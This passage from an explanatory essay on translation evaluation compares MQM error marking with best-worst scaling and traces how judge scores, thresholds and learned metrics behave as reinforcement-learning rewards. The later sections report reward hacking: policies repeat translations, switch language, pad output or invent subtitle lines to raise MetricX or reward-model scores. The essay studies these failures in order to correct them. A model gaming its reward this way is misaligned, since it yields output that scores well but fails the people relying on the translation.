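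Four students of linguistics or translation, one for each language pair, marked errors in the translations under MQM with the usual weights. They also gave each translation an overall score from 0 to 6 for how well it reflected the style and feeling of the original. For a sample of paragraphs, they then used best-worst scaling, in which an evaluator picks only the best and the worst of several versions, usually four or five. Four professional translators gave overall scores to a sample and highlighted good and bad wording, but did not use MQM.

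The table gives the share of cases in which each method placed the human translation above the leading machine systems (GPT-4o, Google Translate, DeepL and Qwen):

| Evaluator and method | Human translation ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Students, MQM | 42.7% |
| Students, overall score | 42.5% |
| Students, best-worst scaling | 82.1% |
| Professionals, overall score | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted to mark MQM errors | 5.4–9.6% |

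Using MQM, the students rated nearly 60% of the human translations no better than machine output. Zhang and colleagues summarize the success rate of best-worst scaling as 80–100%, but it ranged from 67% for German–English to 95% for German–Chinese.

Part of the gap between the two methods arises because MQM can give two translations the same error count, and such ties counted against it here, while best-worst scaling forces a choice. But forcing a choice does not by itself favour human translations, since random picks would have chosen one less than half the time. The same students could evidently see differences that their error marks had not recorded. About one in six of GPT-4o's translations had no marked errors, yet Zhang and colleagues found them weaker than the human versions in wording or overall style.

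Expertise made as much difference as the method. On a scale from 0 to 6, students gave human translations an average of 5.0 and GPT-4o's translations 4.6. Professionals using the same scale gave the human translations 5.0 and GPT-4o's 3.2. A simple score can therefore work well if the person giving it knows what to look for. The study does not show how professionals would have done with MQM. In the news study by Freitag and colleagues, professionals using MQM ranked all three human translations above the machine ones, though news leaves less room for invention than a novel does.

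Using these percentages to judge a method also assumes that the human translation was better. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that experienced translators can read the whole book and research its background. It is reasonable for published translations as a group, but some paragraphs by good translators are surely worse than the machine's, so a perfect method would probably not reach 100%. MQM did succeed against the five weaker machine systems, where the students' error marks favoured the human translation 91% of the time.

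### When an inventive choice counts as a mistake

An error count can deduct points for choices that improve a translation. Some of the errors that the students marked in human translations were deliberate choices. *Wuthering Heights* describes a carving of "crumbling griffins", and a Chinese translator wrote "monsters" because griffins have no significance in Chinese culture. One student marked this as an accuracy error, and another objected when a translator replaced a German "Latin school" with a prestigious kind of Chinese school. Professional translators told Zhang and colleagues that they sometimes omit things or slightly alter the meaning to improve the expression.

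The students were being reasonable, because a scholar studying Emily Brontë's imagery would want the griffins. Their guidelines covered accuracy but did not specify who the translation was for.

Model judges make similar mistakes even when instructed to accept inventive solutions. In *The Diamond Arm*, another film that Zamaraeva and colleagues used, one character mocks a man with a bandaged eye by calling him "Kutuzov", after a one-eyed Russian general. Opus changed the name to "Nelson", and the human evaluator accepted this. The model judge also wrote that the substitution was legitimate. But when two translations differed only in the name, it recorded a major error for the one with "Nelson" and no error that serious for the other. Reading its comments without its scores would not have revealed the penalty.

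In another case the inventive choice was to stay close to the source. In *Ivan Vasilievich Changes Profession*, Ivan the Terrible turns up in modern Moscow and dismisses a neighbour's wife with "Leave me, old woman, I am in sorrow". The approved translation is nearly word for word because the tsar's archaic, royal manner is the joke. A model judge that assessed the whole film without the notes marked the line as a major style error for being too literal to be funny. Telling judges to favour either free or literal translations would not fix both this mistake and the one about Nelson.

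Marking errors is also awkward when the problem is not in any particular word. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Mapping*, had people evaluate 7,530 translations of social media posts, poems, literary prose and sentences full of idioms or cultural references. They chose an overall five-point scale over MQM because misunderstanding slang tends to make the whole sentence wrong, and evaluators would then have to guess which words to highlight. They also show existing metrics giving high scores to incorrect literal translations and low scores to correct idiomatic ones.

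### Giving credit for merits

An obvious response is to count merits as well. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral Ruiz (2022), in *Creativity in translation*, define creativity as novelty combined with acceptability, so unusual wording counts only if it is also acceptable. For a Kurt Vonnegut story translated into Catalan and Dutch, all their reviewers rated unaided human translations the most creative, machine output corrected by people second, and uncorrected machine output the least.

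Zhang, Eger and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproduction*, applied this kind of scoring to 23 models and excerpts from 11 books. They looked at "units of creative potential", which are places in the source that call for an inventive solution, such as metaphors and wordplay. Human translators scored 0.246 for creativity, and the best model, Mistral-Large, 0.167. Only three combinations of model and prompt scored above 0.1, and the rest were at or near zero. Models that understood the source well still translated these places literally or chose something that did not fit the context, and prompts that asked for creativity helped only a little.

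Because the units come from the source, a translator can't earn credit by decorating plain sentences. The same feature makes the method miss some good work. A translator who has to give up a pun may add another two lines later, where the source has none, and a score based only on the marked places would count the lost pun but not the new one.

Another approach is to ask about literary quality directly. For *LITRANSPROQA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 45 questions from textbooks, research and interviews with translators, such as whether the terminology is consistent and whether the translation conveys the author's voice. Seven professional literary translators rated the importance of each question, and Zhang and colleagues dropped those that averaged below 4 out of 5. They also dropped questions that a model answered the same way more than about 90% of the time, since these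 could not separate good translations from bad, which left 25. A model answers each question with yes (1 point), maybe (0.5) or no (0). The score is the average, which can be weighted toward the questions that translators rated highly.

On test paragraphs from the 2024 corpus, LiTransProQA ranked the human translation above the leading machine systems 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the best earlier metric and 45.3% for students using MQM. It came close to the students' error counts, but those were far behind best-worst scaling and the professionals.

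### Fifteen readers and fifteen novels

Newer machine translations were a harder test. For *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 people who read at least a dozen books a year. Each person read openings of about 8,000 words from two recent novels, in both a published English translation and a machine translation. The 15 novels were originally in French, Polish or Japanese, and each had two readers. Half the readings began with the human version, and the readers did not know which version was which.

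The machine translations had already passed a strict review. GPT-5.4 translated each novel in pieces and checked each piece with a modified version of LiTransProQA. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the literary quality. Any piece with a major problem went back for revision, up to a fixed number of rounds.

After reading both openings in full, readers preferred the human version in 19 of 30 cases, which was not a statistically significant difference. A day later, they compared the same texts side by side in passages of about 300 words and preferred the human version in 522 of 772 cases (68%), which was significant. The two readers of each book agreed on 64% of passages but chose the same complete opening for only six of the 15 books. The choice between whole openings may therefore depend more on personal taste, while the quality of a sentence or paragraph is easier to agree on.

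Averages also hide large differences between books. Readers chose the machine's passages only 4% of the time for one novel and 88% for another, *Hooked*, where both readers consistently preferred the machine. The machine's translations also varied more in quality within a book. Readers highlighted at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the machine's passages, but in only 12% of the human translators' passages.

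All the automatic metrics scored the machine translations higher than the human ones. LiTransProQA gave the machine an average of 0.996 and the human translations 0.920. The machine's drafts were revised until they passed a version of this test or the rounds ran out, so a high score is unsurprising. An average of 0.996 also means that the answer to almost every question was yes, and Zhang and colleagues had originally removed questions with such lopsided answers because they were uninformative. But this revision can't be the whole explanation, because COMETKiwi and MetricX weren't used in it and also gave the machine higher scores.

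The readers' marks predicted their preferences much better than the metrics did. For every 1,000 words, readers highlighted about 108 as good and 43 as poor in the human translations, compared with 69 and 101 in the machine translations. The number of good words minus the number of poor words predicted which passage a reader preferred in 92% of cases without a tie. Readers highlighted the words just before choosing, which makes this result less impressive. It still shows that marks can reflect a preference when evaluators are allowed to record merits as well as faults. Because the human translations also had fewer poor words, a plain error count by these readers would have favoured them on average.

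Both studies compared translations into only a few languages. In a small follow-up by Ferstler and colleagues, five native speakers read machine and human translations into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, and preferred the human passage in 103 of 111 cases. Results for English may therefore overstate the quality of machine translation.

### Marking errors or comparing versions

MQM is a form of analytic scoring, in which an evaluator judges separate features and a formula combines them. Comparison skips the formula, so nobody has to decide in advance how many points a rhyme is worth. It can also be efficient. If an evaluator of four versions picks W as the best and Z as the worst, this settles five of the six possible pairings, leaving only the order of X and Y unknown. The usual score for a version is

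(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown.

Comparative judgement is a related method for marking exams. Examiners see two candidates' translations of the same passage and say which is better, and repeat this for many pairs. A statistical model then looks for the quality values *q* that best explain their choices, typically assuming that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(qᵢ − qⱼ)).

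If three quarters of examiners prefer candidate i to another candidate, the difference in quality between the two is ln 3, or about 1.1. These values have no natural pass mark, since they only measure candidates relative to each other. To set one, an examining body would have to include some translations it already considered just good enough and pass the candidates who ranked above them. By contrast, the American Translators Association's limit of 18 error points doesn't depend on who else takes the exam.

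Comparison has the same weakness when every version is bad. Suppose an evaluator has to choose between version D of the leaflet line, which forbids the normal dose without a prescription, and a version that leaves out the dose limit. The evaluator will pick one, although both would fail an error count and neither should reach a patient.

Error counts are also better for diagnosis. A translator who learns that a colleague's version was the best of four doesn't know what to improve, and Zhang and colleagues accept that best-worst scaling gives less help with correcting a text than MQM does. Errors are also easier to dispute. A translator can answer a marked error by pointing to the source, a dictionary or the brief, but has little to say to an examiner who simply liked another version more. And for many texts, merits beyond accuracy and clarity hardly matter. Wit in a dose warning, for example,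 would help few patients and might lead some to take it less seriously.

Preferences can also depend on things other than the translation. In 28 of the 30 comparisons of whole openings, Ferstler's readers preferred the version they believed was human, although they identified the machine correctly only 17 times. They had guessed the origin of each text before comparing the two, so they may have disliked whatever they took for machine output, or they may have assumed that the better version must be human.

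An experiment with labels can separate these explanations. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI models chose between a science-fiction passage by the French writer Raymond Queneau and an AI's rewrite of it. Without labels, they chose the rewrite 79% of the time. This fell to 46% when a label correctly identified it as AI-generated, and rose to 85% when the labels wrongly presented it as human-written. Both passages stayed the same, so the labels changed the choice. The experiment tested models, not Ferstler's readers, but it is a good reason to hide a text's origin from any judge.

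People can still prefer attractive wording to accuracy when they don't know a translation's origin. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models revise their own literary translations. People preferred the revised version for fluency in 98% of comparisons, but their preferences on faithfulness were much more mixed. When one model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote its translations without seeing the source, an automatic error-based score rose by 2.0 points for fluency and fell by 3.8 for accuracy, even though the prompt included an instruction not to change the meaning.

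Ferstler's readers could not have noticed such a loss, because they judged the English without seeing the original, as buyers of a translated novel do. In one passage they preferred the machine's "bento containers" to "plastic containers". The machine's phrase is more vivid, but a reader would have to check the original to know whether it is also more accurate.

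## Rewarding a set of acceptable outputs

Error counts and comparisons between versions both describe how good a translation is, but a designer still has to turn them into a reward. Suppose a client would accept version A, B or C of the leaflet line, and a judge with a slight taste for formal English scores each version from 0 to 1. A ("Do not exceed the indicated dose except by medical prescription") gets 1.0. B ("Do not take more than the stated dose unless your doctor tells you to") and C ("Never take more than the label says unless a doctor has told you otherwise") get 0.9 each. D, which forbids the normal dose without a prescription, gets 0. Four possible rewards are:

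| Version | Similarity to one reference (B) | Membership of the acceptable set | Threshold (a score of 0.8 or more) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Similarity here is the share of a version's words that also appear in B. Each version's ranking reward is the share of the other versions it ranks above. B ranks above C only because this ranking allows no ties.

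Similarity to B puts D ahead of A and C, as BLEU did. Membership and the threshold give the same rewards here, but membership depends on what the client would accept, while the threshold depends on the judge's score. If the judge missed D's fault and gave it 0.85, D would earn the full reward under the threshold. MQM's pass mark is a threshold of this kind. The ranking puts D last, but it widens the gap between A and B from 0.1 to 0.33 and separates B from C, which the judge scored equally.

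### Writing down the acceptable set

Rewarding any output in the acceptable set requires knowing which outputs belong to it. The simplest approach is to collect more references. Dreyer and Marcu compared human and machine translations from Arabic, putting several metrics on a scale where 0 is perfect. With one reference, the machines' average BLEU score was 1.15 times the humans', and with three references it was 1.38 times. Their own metric, HyTER, counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the nearest one in their networks of billions of translations, and it gave a ratio of 1.9. Human ratings separated the two groups far more sharply, with a ratio of nearly 10.

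A training reward has to work on short outputs, where the networks helped less consistently. For single sentences from Chinese, HyTER's correlation with the amount of correction human annotators thought necessary was about 0.7, against 0.61 for BLEU with four references. For Arabic it was about 0.64, slightly below BLEU's 0.68. The networks also took one annotator two hours or more per sentence to build, and Dreyer and Marcu recommended two or three annotators. At five hours per sentence, 10,000 training sentences would take 50,000 hours.

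More seriously, a translation with a dangerous error can be very close to the set. Inserting "more than" before "the stated dose" would make D acceptable. That is two edits in a 13-word sentence, or 15%, less than the 19% average for independent human translations from Arabic. A reward based on distance would therefore score D above many good translations. Requiring an exact match would exclude D, but also those good translations.

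A judge can instead decide whether an output belongs to the set without a list of acceptable outputs. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, takes this approach to Buddhist scriptures in Pali, where a plain modern translation and a very literal one may both be defensible. Metzger argues that a translation needs support from the source text but need not match any one human version. Strong models scored weaker models' translations without seeing a human version. The 10% they rated riskiest contained 82% of the major errors that a panel of models had identified with the help of a human translation. Judges no stronger than the translators did clearly worse, which is a concern for training because the policy may become as strong as its judge.

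### How rewards become probabilities

Designers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's outputs, and it is zero when the policy hasn't changed. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another can't help, so R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every output. Rearranging this gives the formula that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in full:

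π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory, and describes how people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. For any two outputs, it means that

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((R(A) − R(B))/β).

Only differences in reward matter, and they matter in proportion to 1/β. Suppose the starting model writes A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 25% and D 5%. The best policies are then:

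| Version | Start | Set or threshold, β = 0.2 | Judge's score, β = 0.2 | Judge's score, β = 0.02 | Ranking, β = 0.2 | Similarity to B, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 42% | 55% | 99% | 86% | 6% |
| B | 30% | 32% | 25% | 0.5% | 12% | 85% |
| C | 25% | 26% | 21% | 0.4% | 2% | 6% |
| D | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 4% |

When A, B and C all receive a reward of 1, they split D's 5% in proportion to their original shares. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, the ideal policy approaches the starting model with its wrong outputs removed as the penalty weakens.

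If the reward is the judge's own scores instead, the gap of 0.1 multiplies A's advantage over B by exp(0.5), or about 1.6, when β is 0.2, but by exp(5), or about 148, when β is 0.02. At the lower β, the policy produces almost nothing but A, even though the judge only slightly prefers it. If that preference came from one judge's taste for formal English, the policy will produce formal English almost every time.

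Reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences, may well have arbitrary preferences of this kind. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions. Scores from six leading reward models correlated less strongly with the average human rating when the answers were of similar quality. Some drop is expected, because correlations usually fall when the differences to detect are smaller. But a small β magnifies these small differences.

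*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) measures the loss of variety using only the distribution among correct outputs, so moving probability away from D doesn't count as a loss. It calculates exp(H), where H is the entropy of that distribution, to get the effective number of different solutions. Three equally likely versions would give 3. The starting model and the policy trained on membership both have an effective 2.9 acceptable versions. Training on the judge's score reduces the number to 2.7 at β = 0.2 and 1.1 at β = 0.02.

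### Why equal rewards can still narrow the output

The formula describes the best policy, but a real training run may produce a different one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, compares each output with a group sampled for the same task. In 16 samples from the starting model above, A would appear an average of 6.4 times, B 4.8, C 4 and D 0.8. A, B and C earn the same reward, but A gets more reinforcement than C because it appears more often, and it then appears even more often in the next group.

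*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) demonstrates this feedback in a toy problem with three correct outputs and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Even when all three outputs started equally likely, one became more likely by chance, and training then favoured it. Rare outputs are hard to recover because training can't reinforce an output that the policy never samples. If C fell to 1%, it would appear in only about 15% of groups of 16 samples.

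Chance isn't necessary once one output has a lead. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that with perfectly smooth training on the average reward, the log of the ratio between two outputs' probabilities changes at the rate

p₁a₁ − p₂a₂,

where p is an output's probability and a is its reward minus the policy's average reward. If two outputs earn the same, the likelier one pulls ahead. Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, which seems too strong for a finite run with a flat reward. As D disappears, the average reward approaches 1, a approaches zero for the other versions, and the narrowing slows down. A penalty for leaving the starting model also works against it.

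But the penalty may not be enough. Dymetman trained a tiny model to generate sequences of three symbols in which the first matched the last. There were nine valid sequences, but the model's output at each step depended only on the previous symbol, so it couldn't represent the ideal mixture. With β at 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol, and with β at 0.01 it put 99.6% on just one of them. Even a version that could represent the ideal mixture collapsed when β was very small. These toy experiments show that flat rewards can narrow output, but they don't measure how much this happens in large models.

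### How much variety do trained models lose?

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this on problems where software can check both whether an answer is right and which right answer it is. One type of problem asks for a way to colour the points of a network, and an example has six valid colourings. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with three methods on each of five types of problem. In 14 of the 15 cases, two correct answers to the same problem were less likely to differ after training. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way, and after training with one of the methods this fell to as few as 22.

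Seven frontier models also produced little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol made eight attempts at each of 128 colouring problems, and every attempt was correct, but it produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. d'Aliberti and colleagues had no earlier versions of these models to compare with, so this result doesn't show which stage of training was responsible.

Open-ended writing is harder to measure because someone has to decide when two answers are different. Jiang and colleagues had each of 25 models answer each of 100 questions 50 times, then used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8 out of 1. Different models also gave similar answers, which Jiang and colleagues called an "Artificial Hivemind".

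In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same question will resemble each other even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% still had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two or three times as often, so this explains only part of the effect. They also found plenty of repetition. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. But they note that nobody had measured how much people repeat each other.

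*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) provides that comparison for 23 models in 13 languages. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, answers from different models 0.750, and answers from different people 0.657. Comparing the last two figures is fairer, because a person asked the same question repeatedly would probably repeat themselves too. Some of the difference may come from shared style rather than shared ideas. These surveys are good evidence that models vary less than people do, but weak evidence that rewards are the cause, because they don't compare models before and after training.

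### Rewarding variety

One remedy is to reinforce rare correct outputs more strongly. Lochab and colleagues modified GRPO to do this and tested the change on mathematics problems with three models. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts was 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Success on a single attempt barely changed for two models and fell by about 2 points for the smallest.

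Their ideal policy gives every correct output the same probability, which makes more sense for solution methods than for sentences. Most of the billions of translations in a HyTER network are combinations that a translator would rarely choose, so a policy that sampled them equally would write many odd sentences. For translation, a better goal is to keep the starting model's relative probabilities among acceptable outputs, provided those probabilities are sensible.

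Sinha and colleagues divide each output's reward by how often that output appears in the group. In theory, probabilities then become proportional to rewards, so the judge's scores of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 would give A 36% and B and C 32% each. Small differences in score therefore lead to small differences in probability, but a bad output also keeps some probability if it scores above zero. If the judge gave D 0.2 for getting most of the words right, D would end up with 7%, more than it started with.

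d'Aliberti and colleagues save one example of each correct solution that the model finds and have it practise them all equally often. This raised both accuracy and variety in small models, though it can't preserve a solution that the model never found. A stronger penalty for leaving the starting model could also maintain variety, but on average it cost accuracy.

Other researchers change the objective. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) trains a model to match a target distribution of solutions. It attributes collapse to the direction in which most methods measure the distance between the model and the target. Measuring in that direction mainly penalizes outputs that are unlikely under the target, so a model can do well by repeating one good answer. Measuring in the other direction penalizes leaving good answers out, but it requires samples from the target, which are hard to get. *Evolving Language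 Models without Labels* (2025) adds a bonus for correct reasoning that differs from the model's other correct reasoning.

In translation, giving a policy a bonus for varied outputs is risky. The policy could earn the bonus by replacing a natural phrase with a strange one, and if the judge wrongly accepts some errors, the policy would be rewarded for finding more kinds of them. Some other methods use fewer resources and don't change training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured variety, and d'Aliberti and colleagues found more solutions by combining answers from two models.

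### When sameness is useful

A patient reads one leaflet and gains nothing from the other versions the policy might have written. Patients may even benefit if every box of tablets carries the same warning, because they learn to recognize it. UK law requires this for paracetamol. A lease also needs the same word for the tenant in every clause.

Variety matters more when people want ideas, or when one model serves many people. If every publisher used the same model, hundreds of translated novels might sound alike, even if each translation was acceptable by itself. Alternatives are also useful when requirements change. d'Aliberti and colleagues took sets of eight answers and withdrew something the answers could use, such as an ingredient or a colour. Models trained to keep several solutions were more likely to have an answer that still worked. Similarly, a client who objects to "medical prescription"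 needs a translator who can offer another term. But d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that more solutions are not always better, since some may be costly or risky even though they pass the check.

If the client wants uniform wording, it is best to say so in the brief. If the client requires "tenant", a translation that uses "occupier" is outside the acceptable set and should not be rewarded. If the client has no preference, the reward shouldn't favour either word. The judge also has to see the whole lease, because a policy that picks one of the two words at random in each clause could produce a contract that is unacceptable even though each sentence is acceptable on its own.

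### The limit of a threshold

A threshold protects variety because it rewards all passing outputs equally, but this also means that, like MQM's pass mark, it doesn't reward improvement beyond the threshold. With this kind of reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group of outputs that all pass or all fail, even if some of the failures are much better than others.

Raising the threshold makes the policy improve again, but it can concentrate the policy on one output more than using the judge's score directly would. With a pass mark of 0.95, A earns 1, and B, C and D earn 0. At β = 0.2, the best policy would write A 99% of the time, compared with 55% under the judge's score. A threshold works well only when it falls in a clear gap between the bad outputs and the good ones.

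A designer could combine a threshold with a small bonus for quality. For example, outputs that fail could earn 0, and outputs that pass could earn 1 plus a fifth of the judge's score. A would then earn 1.20, and B and C would each earn 1.18. At β = 0.2, A's share would be about 45% and D's would be close to zero. Training would still reward improvement, and the judge's preference for formal English would have little effect. This works only if the judge fails D, which would otherwise earn nearly as much as the others.

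## What happens when translation metrics are used as rewards

When researchers train translation models, they usually score the output with a learned metric, which is a model that predicts human ratings. Using these metrics as rewards has improved translation models in some experiments, but in others it has taught models not to translate at all. Learned metrics seem well suited to rewarding every acceptable version of the leaflet line because they agree with human ratings much better than BLEU and other word-matching metrics do, and they can give high scores to good wording that no reference contains.

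### How a learned metric is made

COMET is one of the most widely used learned metrics. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, describe how developers make it:

1. People rate machine translations. Most of the public ratings are scores from 0 to 100 from WMT's yearly evaluations, and some newer ones come from MQM error marks.
2. Developers take a language model that has already learned from text in many languages and add a component that outputs a single number.
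3. They give the model a source text, a translation and a reference, and adjust it until its number is close to the human rating. For a version that works without references, they leave the reference out.

MetricX, from Google, predicts a penalty on the MQM scale, from 0 (perfect) to −25 (worst). xCOMET also predicts which words are wrong and labels each error as minor, major or critical. Both can use a reference translation but don't need one.

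The people in step 1 nearly always rated real attempts to translate into the right language, so a learned metric's training data contains few examples of anything else. On a scale from 0 to 1, COMET scored a real system's translations at 0.80 to 0.86 on average, depending on the language pair, and empty lines at 0.34 to 0.39. When the task was to translate English into Russian, translations into Ukrainian scored 0.80, not far below the 0.85 for Russian. Fluent but unrelated Russian sentences scored 0.46. Zouhar and colleagues recommend using separate software to detect empty and wrong-language outputs and scoring them zero. This precaution matters most in training, because a policy may well produce such outputs.

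Modifying a metric to use less computation can also damage it. When Zouhar and colleagues stored COMET's numbers at very low precision, the average score it gave English–German translations rose from 0.82 to 0.85. But it agreed with people about which of two systems was better for only 39% of pairs, down from 89%.

### Rewards for individual words

A single score for a long sentence doesn't show the policy which words were wrong. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, used xCOMET's error marks to give every word its own reward. They compared the standard MQM weights with a gentler set:

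| Word | MQM weights | Gentler weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 8 |
| Part of a minor error | −1 | 4 |
| Part of a major error | −5 | 2 |
| Part of a critical error | −25 | 1 |

In an English–French test, training with the MQM weights left the model's COMET score unchanged at 86.0 out of 100, while the gentler weights raised it to 87.2. Ramos and colleagues think sudden jumps in reward made learning unstable. Weights that suit grading may therefore work poorly for training, though this comparison covered only one language pair.

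Under the gentler weights, even a critical error earns a point. Ten correct words earn 80 points, and adding an eleventh word that is a critical error raises the total to 81. Ramos and colleagues say that their training method reduces the advantage of longer outputs by limiting each update. The MQM weights have the opposite problem, because a missing phrase contains no words to mark and so may incur no penalty.

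Two professional translators confirmed part of the improvement when they rated 200 English–German translations from 0 to 100. Their average ratings were 66.9 and 56.1 for the model trained with word-level rewards, compared with 64.5 and 54.2 for the same model before reinforcement learning. A model trained on one xCOMET score per sentence did about as well, with 66.8 and 57.6. On a second set with longer texts, word-level rewards were 2.3 points better than sentence-level ones. The policy had already learned from many human translations between well-resourced languages, so it probably produced few of the strange outputs that fool a metric.

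### Training on MetricX alone

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, worked under harder conditions. They wanted to improve translation for languages with few existing translations, so they trained on source texts alone and had to use a metric that needs no reference. They found that MetricX gave good scores to outputs that a person would reject immediately. One source sentence, about making gymnastics safe, needed a Chinese translation:

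| Output | MetricX score (0 is best) |
|---|---|
| A translation into Korean | −2.36 |
| An English paraphrase | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation, followed by a label and the same translation again | −2.91 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry | −2.05 |

WMT's weights deduct 5 points for a single major error, so MetricX penalized a failure to translate less than one badly mistranslated phrase. For a sentence about a doorbell company, the English paraphrase scored −0.66, far better than the −3.70 for a Chinese translation with invented details, so a policy that sampled both would learn to write English.

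Repeating the translation exploits the format of MetricX's input, in which the reference, if there is one, comes after the translation. When a policy writes its translation twice, the second copy can look like a perfectly matching reference. One very small model did this in every output after training on the metric alone, but larger models did not.

The larger models failed in another way. When Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a model that covers about 100 languages, on MetricX's scores, the share of its outputs in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. Models trained like this could learn to repeat the source sentence, which the metric can score as perfect, as a crude measure of closeness would.

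### Adding alignment and language checks

Liu and colleagues then combined three scores into one reward:

- r = −25, if the output is in the wrong language
- r = MetricX + 20 × F, otherwise

Language-identification software decides which line applies. F measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. A second model looks for pairs of words with similar meanings in context, and

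F = 2 × number of pairs / (words in source + words in translation).

Padding adds words without adding pairs, and omissions remove pairs, so both lower F. But F can also be exploited, because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. In early experiments the policy could do this by mixing languages, and ordinary language identification often missed the mixing. Liu and colleagues therefore added software that finds foreign words within a sentence and removes them before calculating F.

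They trained LLaMAX with different parts of the reward. The BLEU and xCOMET figures below are for translation out of the main test languages, with the minimum xCOMET score for any output in the wrong language:

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
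| All three parts | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

Human references averaged 62 tokens (words or pieces of words). The language check stopped most of the wrong-language outputs, but without word alignment the translations were still far too long. xCOMET scored these padded translations slightly higher, so a designer who used it to choose between the last two rewards would have chosen the wrong one. BLEU, the cruder metric, scored the padded translations lower.

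The full reward raised the translations' average score from 57 to 67 out of 100, as judged by a Gemini model, across 1,414 source–target language pairs. Native speakers also compared translations from before and after training. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's version in 42% of cases and the starting model's in about 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and about 10%. The rest were ties. This is good evidence that the translations improved, at least in those two language pairs.

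### Does word alignment favour formal equivalence?

Word alignment rewards a translation for having a counterpart for each source word and little else, which is close to Nida's description of formal equivalence. The leaflet line shows how strong the effect could be. Matching the words by hand, with at most one partner each, gives:

| Version | Words | Pairs with the 8 Spanish words | 20 × F |
|---|---|---|---|
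| A: "Do not exceed the indicated dose except by medical prescription" | 10 | 8 | 17.8 |
| B: "Do not take more than the stated dose unless your doctor tells you to" | 14 | 7 | 12.7 |
| D: "Do not take the stated dose unless a doctor prescribes it" | 11 | 7 | 14.7 |

A leads B by about 5 points, which equals the penalty for a major error. This is more than the point or two A would lose for stiff wording under the patient brief, so the policy would learn to write for pharmacists. D also leads B by 2 points. B would still get the higher combined reward if MetricX scored D's mistake as a major error, but if MetricX did not penalize the mistake, the reward would be higher for D, the dangerous version.

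Real alignment software is more flexible than this count and may find more pairs in B. Literal wording may also be a price worth paying when a model would otherwise invent or omit whole clauses, as LLaMAX did in some languages. But the results suggest that Liu and colleagues could have used less of it. They tried several weights for F, including:

| Weight of F | BLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
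| 0 | 12.9 | −4.4 | 73.6 |
| 5 | 18.3 | −4.8 | 74.0 |
| 20 | 19.7 | −5.3 | 72.5 |
| 25 | 16.7 | −5.4 | 71.1 |

They chose a weight of 20 because it gave the highest BLEU score, arguing that training on one learned metric may inflate scores on others. The worry is reasonable, but BLEU favours wording close to a reference. A weight of 5 achieved the best xCOMET score and 80% of the gain in BLEU. Nobody asked readers whether the translations became more literal as the weight rose, which would have tested this directly.

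### Updating the reward model during training

A metric can also become less reliable as the policy changes. *RIVAL* trained a policy to translate Chinese video subtitles into English. It first trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations to those of the untrained policy, and the reward model did so 99.5% of the time. The reward rose steadily during the policy's training, but the policy learned to add translations of lines that were not in the source. According to GPT-4o, the policy's translations improved at first and then got worse. The reward model's near-perfect accuracy applied only to the kind of output the policy wrote before training.

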